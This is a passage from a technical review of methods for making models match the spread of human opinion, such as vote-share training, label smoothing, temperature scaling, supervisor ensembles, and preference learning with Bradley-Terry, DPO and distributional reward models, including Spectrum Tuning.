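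Kohli calls the DICES-990 result exploratory. That dataset has two possible answers instead of three, and the majority chose "unsafe" for 83.5% of the items, so its thresholds may differ for reasons unrelated to the subject.

Training on vote shares still did better than training on majority labels when Kohli tested against 20 votes per item held out from training, with an entropy correlation of 0.577 compared with 0.425. But ChaosNLI records only how many people chose each answer, not who they were, so the same people could have supplied both the training votes and the test votes.

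Kohli always used all 100 votes on each of 467 validation items to decide when to stop training, even when the training set had only three votes per item. That is 46,700 votes for validation, compared with about 6,500 for training. At the five cents per vote that Nie and colleagues paid, validation would cost about $2,300 and training about $330. A project that collected only three votes per item for both might do worse than the table suggests.

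With ten votes, adding a third of a vote to every answer before computing the shares lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost matching the 0.136 from 100 votes with the same random seed. The entropy correlation rose only from 0.594 to 0.617, compared with 0.640 for 100 votes. The added fractions prevent zeros in the target, but they don't provide the opinions that more votes would add.

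Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method on DICES-990 and a smaller safety dataset. It gave one answer a probability above 99% on 92% of the items in DICES-990 and 98% of those in the smaller dataset. This is expected, because the method assumes that each item has a single true label.

### Softening every item by the same amount

The obvious alternative to collecting extra votes is to make the student less confident. Temperature scaling does this after training, while label smoothing does it during training by replacing each majority label with a fixed mixture, such as 80% for the majority answer and 10% for each of the other two.

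Kohli tried five strengths of label smoothing. The table shows two of them beside the other methods, with the KL divergence also given separately for the third of the items where people agreed most and the third where they disagreed most:

| Training target | KL, all items | KL, clearest third | KL, most contested third | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
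| Majority label, then temperature scaling | 0.212 | – | – | 0.491 |
| Smoothed to 80/10/10 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed to 67/17/17 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing improved the average match considerably, but the entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at every smoothing strength, about the same as with majority labels.

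If 98 people in 100 choose one answer to the first item and 62 choose one answer to the second, label smoothing still gives both items a target of 80/10/10, so the training data doesn't show which item is more contested. The student is still somewhat less certain about items that are hard for it to classify, which produces its correlation of nearly 0.49 without any vote shares. Stronger smoothing brings the predictions closer to people's answers on contested items but makes them worse on clear ones.

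Temperature scaling has the same limitation. With two possible answers, it never changes how items rank by the model's uncertainty. With three, it can change the ranking slightly, but it has no information about which items people dispute. Kohli's first temperature test was rather weak because it fitted the temperature to majority labels. A fairer test fitted the temperature to vote shares and applied it to the students trained with label smoothing. The best of them reached a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, still well behind the student trained on vote shares.

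The pattern was even clearer with RoBERTa-large, a bigger model. Its entropy correlation was 0.351 to 0.366 when trained with label smoothing and 0.615 when trained on vote shares.

### A more favorable result for softening

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argued that a well-calibrated model has already captured human disagreement, so nobody needs to collect several votes per item. They started with a BERT model trained on single labels and trained it further on about 36,000 items with five votes each, using majority labels, smoothed labels or vote shares. They also tried temperature scaling without any further training. These are the average Jensen-Shannon distances from the human shares on the two parts of ChaosNLI (lower is better):

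| Method | ChaosNLI-S | ChaosNLI-M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| Majority labels | 0.261 | 0.348 |
| Best label smoothing | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Shares of five votes | 0.192 | 0.276 |
| Best temperature | 0.200 | 0.233 |

Vote shares did best on the first part and softening did best on the second, which seems to support their view that softening is a good substitute. However, the comparison favors softening in three ways:

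- Wang and colleagues picked the best temperatures on the test items, which they acknowledge is not a valid way to choose them. With temperatures chosen on other data, the distances were 0.227 and 0.290, worse than vote shares on both parts.
- They used a different smoothing strength for each part of ChaosNLI but never softened the model trained on vote shares. On ChaosNLI-M, its average confidence was 79% and its accuracy only 58%, so softening would probably have helped it too.
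- ChaosNLI contains only items on which the original five annotators split three to two. Making a model less confident about everything works better when nearly everything in the test is contested.

On more ordinary items with five votes each, temperature scaling reduced the majority expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.019 to 0.004 but increased the distance between the model's predictions and the vote shares from 0.165 to 0.174. Wang and colleagues suspect that five votes were too few to give accurate shares. Scaling may also have made the model too uncertain about items on which people agreed.

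Wang and colleagues measured average distance and ECE, neither of which shows whether a model distinguishes contested items from clear ones, so their result is compatible with Kohli's. Softening can be enough for someone who only needs the right overall level of confidence, but a moderator who wants to find contested comments needs item-specific information.

In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) found both effects. They softened a RoBERTa model until its average entropy matched people's. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281 on one part of ChaosNLI and from 0.799 to 0.324 on the other, but the softened model was no longer confident about any item on the first part. They then replaced 10,000 training items that had one label each with 1,000 that had ten each, which kept the total number of labels the same. This reduced the divergence to 0.203 and 0.179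 and also improved accuracy against the majority of 100 labels. Some of that gain may have come from the choice of items, since the 1,000 came from ChaosNLI and so resembled the test items. With the total number of labels fixed, using five, ten or twenty per item made no difference.

Softening also requires some human data, because someone has to decide how much to soften. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares, using three model sizes on each of three datasets. The temperatures fitted to majority labels softened too little in all nine cases. On ChaosNLI, those fitted to vote shares were roughly two to three and a half times as high. Fitting them requires a separate set of items with human vote shares, which Zhou and colleagues used to fit theirs.

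An ensemble therefore needs to beat a single weak supervisor whose predictions have the right temperature, on entropy correlation or resolution as well as on KL divergence.

### Training on one vote at a time

Votes don't have to become shares before training. In *stochastic label sampling*, the student trains on one randomly drawn vote per item and draws a new one at the start of each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved that this has the same expected objective as training on the shares. For the comment with shares of (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), the student's expected loss is

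0.62 × (−log p₁) + 0.25 × (−log p₂) + 0.13 × (−log p₃)

which is the cross-entropy to those shares. Sampling only adds noise to each training step. The amount is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so it is zero when everyone agrees and 0.54 for this comment.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes on each of 10,000 photographs. They scored each student by its cross-entropy to the full vote shares on photographs it hadn't trained on (lower is better). With five votes per photograph, the cross-entropy was 0.586 for training on shares and 0.560 for sampling one vote at a time. With ten votes, it was 0.579 and 0.549. They also tried going through the votes one at a time in two fixed orders. Sampling and both fixed orders beat shares at each of the four numbers of votes tested.

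This advantage is promising but uncertain. None of the 12 results is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and with only five runs per method, none could have been. The loss from training on shares was also higher with 50 votes than with 25 (0.563 against 0.539), so chance differences between runs may be about as large as some of the gains.

With all the votes available, sampling and shares did about equally well (losses of 0.505 and 0.510) and far better than majority labels (0.728). When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions between photographs, the loss rose to 2.297 and accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This confirms that each photograph needs its own votes, but shuffling can give a photograph of a cat the votes for a truck, so the student loses the correct answer as well as the pattern of disagreement.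 Shuffling only among photographs with the same majority label would have tested the disagreement alone. Kohli's label smoothing experiment is better evidence on that point because it keeps the majority answer and removes only the differences in disagreement.

For weak supervisors, the proof means that training on a randomly chosen supervisor's label at each pass has the same expected objective as training on the ensemble mean. Sampling the labels might help the student ignore random errors, but it can't correct a wrong mean. The labels also have to keep changing. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled label for 50 passes before drawing another, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

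### How many votes is a group of models worth?

Suppose 62% of people would call a comment abusive, and five supervisors each cast one yes/no vote. If they vote independently and each says yes with a probability of 62%, the standard error of the share of yes votes is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 5), or 0.22. Even five ideal supervisors therefore give a very rough estimate for one comment.

Real supervisors don't vote independently. If the average correlation between the votes of n supervisors is ρ, a standard formula for their effective number is

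n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five supervisors count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.38. Ten count as about 1.8, and no number of supervisors can count as more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, also on ChaosNLI. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391 on one part of the dataset, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent voters. Groups of five counted as 1.96, and adding more similar models could raise this to at most about 2.6.

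Other sets of models give somewhat different results. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labeled products for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a correlation of 0.5 is realistic for closely related supervisors. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5, and model family, prompt style and training seed did not account for their shared errors.

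These figures are hard to apply to human opinion because they measure errors against one correct answer. Even people who vote independently have correlated "errors" by this measure, since more of them disagree with the majority on contested items. A good set of supervisors should show this correlation too.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how far the vote shares of a panel of 32 language models were from the human shares. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have the same average squared error. On the three parts of ChaosNLI, the panel was as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. They estimate that adding more models with similar errors would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

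The limit exists because adding models to a panel shrinks only the errors that differ between them, while the errors they share remain. By contrast, the error of m randomly chosen people is proportional to 1/m, so it can be made as small as the budget allows.

Each model in this test gave only its top answer. Supervisors that give probabilities could do better, especially with a well-chosen temperature. Choosing the panel's members carefully also helps. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different errors. The panels' vote shares moved closer to people's, and their majority votes became slightly more accurate. But this selection used human votes, so they still have to be collected.

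### A fixed panel and fresh annotators

Even if 32 models are worth about three people, using the three-vote row in Kohli's first table to predict how well their student would do could be very misleading. No experiment has tested this, and the following argument is an inference from the results above.

Suppose there are 100 similar sarcastic comments, and 62% of people would call each of them abusive. A fixed panel of supervisors puts the share at 52% every time, an error of 10 percentage points. For a single comment, the panel is much more accurate than asking three people, whose share would typically be off by 28 points. The panel is about as accurate as 24 human votes, by the formula s(1 − s)/e², where s is the true share and e is the panel's error.

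But a student that treats the comments as similar learns from all 100. With three new people for each comment, the average of its 300 votes is typically off by less than three points. With the panel, all 100 targets are ten points too low, so it learns 52%. Three votes per comment become more accurate than the panel after eight comments, and labeling more comments with the same panel doesn't help.

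Shared errors aren't always this harmful. If a panel's members are all too high on one comment and too low on the next, with no pattern the student can learn, those errors partly cancel out too. The effective number measures label quality one item at a time, so it can't distinguish this case from a constant bias. A student could therefore turn out good with a panel worth only two votes and biased with one worth 24.

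Kohli's thresholds also depend on having many different annotators. ChaosNLI doesn't identify the voters, so the three votes on one item could come from different people than the three on the next. If a company hired the same three people to label everything, it would have a fixed panel too, and its student model could learn their shared habits no matter how many items they labeled.

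## Does calibration survive when the strong model learns preferences and writes text?

Most of the students so far were classifiers, which output a probability for each label. A chatbot outputs text, so there is more than one way for it to match human disagreement. Suppose 60 people in 100 think it is rude to open an email with "As I already explained", and a user asks a chatbot about it. Three kinds of output could reflect the split:

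- **A stated estimate.** Asked how people would divide, the chatbot writes that about 60% would find the email rude.
- **The frequency of its answers.** Over many separate conversations, the chatbot answers "yes, it's rude" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time.
- **One answer with several views.** The chatbot explains in a single reply why some people find the phrase rude and others don't.

A classifier's probability for an answer can serve both as an estimate of the share of people who would give that answer and as the frequency with which the model gives it. A chatbot can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it might correctly state that 60% of people would say "yes" but answer "yes" itself in every conversation. *Sample What You Say* (2026) aims to close this gap by aligning models to sample their answers from the distributions they state.

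*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls matching the frequency of people's answers "distributional pluralism" and covering every reasonable answer "Overton pluralism". The same two-sided reply would satisfy Overton pluralism whether people split 60/40 or 95/5, so it can be calibrated to human disagreement only if it also indicates how common each view is.

Training can make a model better at describing disagreement within one answer but worse at reflecting it across many answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on questions that have conflicting answers. It took five answers per question from each model and had GPT-4 classify them as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The chat model gave many more "both" answers, but its answers to the same question varied less. For someone asking about an email, that is probably an improvement,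 since a chatbot that picks a side at random isn't much help. How often a model gives each answer matters more when researchers use it to simulate a population or label data.

Frequencies are also harder to measure in free text. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models answer survey questions in an interview format without seeing the answer options, and a second model assigns each reply to an option. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the measured gap between models and people could therefore come from errors in assigning replies to options.

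### How a 60/40 preference can become a 98/2 output

Chatbots usually learn what people like from pairwise choices, in which annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a score for each reply, called its reward. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

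If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the matching reward gap is log 1.5, about 0.405. A reward model trained on the individual votes has the lowest loss at this gap, so it can be perfectly calibrated on the pair.

The chatbot then trains to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version (the reference model). A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. For the chatbot that balances the two best,

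odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same result without a separate reward model. It treats β times the change in the chatbot's log odds as the reward gap, and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. The table shows how often a fully trained chatbot would choose A over B when 60% of people prefer A:

| β | Chatbot started at 50/50 | Chatbot started at 60/40 |
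|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 55% | 65% |

The chatbot reproduces the human split in only one of these six cases, when it starts at even odds and β is 1. If it already matched that split before training, learning people's preferences makes it worse calibrated at every value of β.

Anyone who has both versions of the chatbot can still recover the split. Multiplying the change in log odds by β gives the gap of 0.405, and so the 60% share. But the split can't be inferred from how often the chatbot gives each answer, and nothing in this training teaches the chatbot to state it.

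### The preference step of Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues added a preference step to their experiment on extracting details from commands to a home assistant. They started with the best student from that experiment, the Bayesian one with the auxiliary confidence loss. The step works as follows:

1. The student generates several outputs for a command.
2. Each supervisor computes how probable it finds each output, and a weighted sum of these values becomes the output's score.
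3. The output with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the output with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. The others play no further part.
4. The student trains on this pair with a cautious version of DPO, which allows for a 10% chance that the order is wrong. Cui and colleagues set β to 2.

If the same step used replies about the email, it would lose most of the supervisors' disagreement. Suppose three of five equally weighted supervisors give "it's rude" a probability of 0.40 and "it's fine" 0.30, while the other two give them 0.10 and 0.30. The averages are 0.28 for "it's rude" and 0.30 for "it's fine", so "it's fine" becomes the preferred reply even though three supervisors favor "it's rude". The student would receive the same ordered pair if all five had strongly favored "it's fine".

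The 10% flip rate, a form of label smoothing applied to pairs, doesn't restore the difference because it is the same for every pair. It sets the target at 90% for the preferred reply, a reward gap of log 9. With β at 2, a student that fits this target perfectly multiplies its odds of choosing the preferred reply by the square root of 9, or 3. Starting from even odds, it would choose that reply 75% of the time whether the supervisors were nearly tied or unanimous. Setting the flip rate separately for each pair, at 40% for a three-to-two vote and zero for a unanimous one, would keep the size of the disagreement in the training data.

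The preference step raised the average F1 score from 0.721 to 0.724 and the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.668 to 0.705. Cui and colleagues report that the students improved with all three random seeds, but the F1 gain is much smaller than the variation between seeds, which was 0.013 before the step and 0.015 after. The commands have correct answers, so the result can't show what the step does to differences of opinion.

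### One reward for many people

A single reward per reply may be unable to match people's choices, even before a chatbot trains on it. Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. A Bradley-Terry model can't predict 60% for all three pairs, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. If all three pairs are equally common in the training data, the best fit predicts about 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C, and 63% for A over C.

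The reward also doesn't show why people made their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator is, "hidden context". They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of people who prefer it to the alternatives.

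In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the low-income minority needs the information badly. Pairwise choices don't record how strongly people feel, so the reply without the grant gets the higher reward. If the split is 80/20 and the chatbot starts from even odds, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of leaving out the grant by 4^10. The chatbot would then mention the grant about once in a million replies, even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated to the 80/20 split.

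People split on such choices fairly often. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared the same chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, the length of the replies played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems worth representing, but some of it may have arisen only because one annotator noticed an error and another didn't.

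Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models either on majority labels or on every annotator's individual label. Using every label made the model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, its average probability for the reply it favored fell from 79% to 67%. But it didn't get better at identifying contested pairs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, while guessing would give 0.5. The drop in confidence looks like the uniform softening seen with classifiers.

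The form of the model is part of the problem, because a reward gap near zero can mean either that people split evenly or that nobody has a preference, and both datasets allow ties.

### Learning a range of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each reply a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and the probability that a person prefers A is

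Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single pair can't determine the spread. Means that are 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1 give a 60/40 split, and so do means 2.5 apart with a standard deviation of 10. As with the Dirichlet strength, the model has to learn the spread from many similar cases. For example, a reply that about half of people prefer to excellent alternatives, and about half prefer to terrible ones, probably divides opinion.

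Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of replies. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. With the version above, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in reward for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% for one trained on both. The method detected a conflict that nobody had labeled in the combined data. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, and people who follow the same instructions may disagree in ways that are harder to detect.

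They used the spread to make the model cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. A cautious version that predicted a probability distribution over rewards did so in 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). This is a good use of disagreement, but it aims to avoid replies that some people would strongly reject, and a chatbot trained this way would not reproduce the split.

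The method's results are weaker on ordinary human disagreement. With its original loss, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from whether each preference was slight or significant, reached 0.615 and 0.582. It predicted which reply people preferred as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. A third model, which predicts the whole distribution of people's 1-to-5 ratings, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results clearly improve on the standard models, but many contested pairs still go undetected.

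Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't solve this either. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner on 73.8% of the contested pairs and 73.1% of those where people agreed. A student trained on such judgments would learn a firm preference on both kinds of pair.

### Several reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an ensemble of weak supervisors for preferences. It trains several reward models and counts each as a weighted vote for the reply it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of reward models that score a reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example with three replies, a reward model with weight 0.6 that ranks them A, B, C and another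 with weight 0.4 that ranks them C, B, A would together match the human shares exactly on all three pairs.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be close to calibrated. If the ensemble has one reward model for each of k randomly chosen people, and each model reproduces its person's choices perfectly, the expected squared error of the ensemble's shares is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points. But nobody has such reward models, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

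They therefore use an approximate method that needs several votes per pair but not the identities of the annotators:

1. Train one reward model on the vote shares.
2. Compute the remaining difference between the ensemble's shares and people's shares on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to predict that difference, add it to the ensemble, and refit all the weights.
4. Repeat until the ensemble has eight models.

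Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models built from Llama-3-8B on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons of Reddit summaries, and a dataset that uses scores from models in place of human votes. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward model that casts a yes/no vote, which would always pick the majority's choice. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat it on new prompts, and the improvement leveled off at around six.

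Beating a single yes/no voter is much easier than it sounds, because that voter can only predict 100% or 0%. On a 60/40 pair its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16, while two reward models that always disagree would predict 50% and have an error of only 0.01. In MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so predicting 50% for every pair would beat the best single voter by 0.12. The Reddit result is better evidence, since the average majority there is 84% and predicting 50% every time would lose by 0.09. But a single model that picked the majority's choice and always gave it 84% would still beat the yes/no voter. A fairer comparison would use the probabilities of one Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the ensemble had learned which pairs divide people.

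Halpern and colleagues also point out that a model can match people's preferences on every pair of replies and still not match them when there are more than two to choose from. Suppose half of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favorite. If people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50/50, but B is the favorite of a third of them. Pairwise votes can't distinguish these populations, and a chatbot always has far more than two possible replies.

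To turn the ensemble into text, Halpern and colleagues suggest training one chatbot per reward model and picking one at random for each request, according to the weights. A small β helps here because each chatbot should be decisive. If chatbots with a total weight of 0.6 choose A 98% of the time and the others choose it 2% of the time, A appears in 59.6% of replies, close to the human share. They didn't train these chatbots, but they did have the reward models rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed between models. Whether the resulting text would match people's preferences is untested.

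### What post-training does to the spread of answers

Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a chatbot, usually by training it on example conversations and then on preferences. It tends to move a model's answers away from the human distribution. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* reported this in 2024, and Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, confirmed it with newer models. They compared three pretrained models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's answer probabilities and the target distribution (lower is better). The instruction-tuned version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn, where the target wasn't human opinion. The results on one set of opinion survey questions were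 typical:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Training on example conversations may narrow a model's answers more than preference learning does. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed one 70-billion-parameter Llama model through its post-training and measured the spread of its survey answers as a multiple of the human spread. The pretrained model started at 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. Training on example conversations lowered this by 0.63, and the preference stage then raised it by 0.05. This is only one model, but the result suggests that removing the preference stage wouldn't be enough to keep the spread.

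Sampling at a higher temperature can correct overconfidence on average, as it did for classifiers, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that this can't recover the diversity that training removes. Sorensen and colleagues don't include a temperature fitted to human answers in their main comparison with people, so it's unclear how much of the gap is simple overconfidence.

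Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on tasks that have many valid answers, such as surveys and ratings by different people. The researchers collected more than 90 such tasks and held some out for testing. Each training example describes the task and then lists a series of answers in random order, and the loss counts only the answers. Since the model can't know which answer comes next, it does best by predicting how common each one is. The same principle applies to training a classifier on one vote at a time. On the seven held-out datasets, the tuned model was closer to the target than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and worse in one.

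The choice of data matters as much as the method. Sorensen and colleagues also trained models in the same format on tasks that mostly test ability, and on an equally small sample of their own tasks. Average divergence was 0.111 after training on the ability tasks and 0.086 after training on the small sample, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 for full Spectrum Tuning. Training on questions with correct answers therefore seems to make models worse at representing opinion. Weak supervisors that learn only from such questions, like those of Cui and colleagues, could have the same problem.

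The damage also seems to be reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level they reached when starting from the pretrained models. A strong model could therefore learn the spread of opinion after its other training, if answers from many people are available to train it on. However, the Spectrum-tuned models were somewhat less useful as chatbots, because they generally did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability and often ignored requests such as "in five words".

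More recent methods aim for different kinds of output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards replies for differing from one another once they are good enough, but this gives the model no reason to produce a view held by 5% of people less often than one held by 95%. *PolyAlign* (2026) is closer to calibration because it trains on the distribution of human responses in each setting, though it mainly addresses chatbots sounding the same everywhere, rather than how often they take each side of a disputed question.
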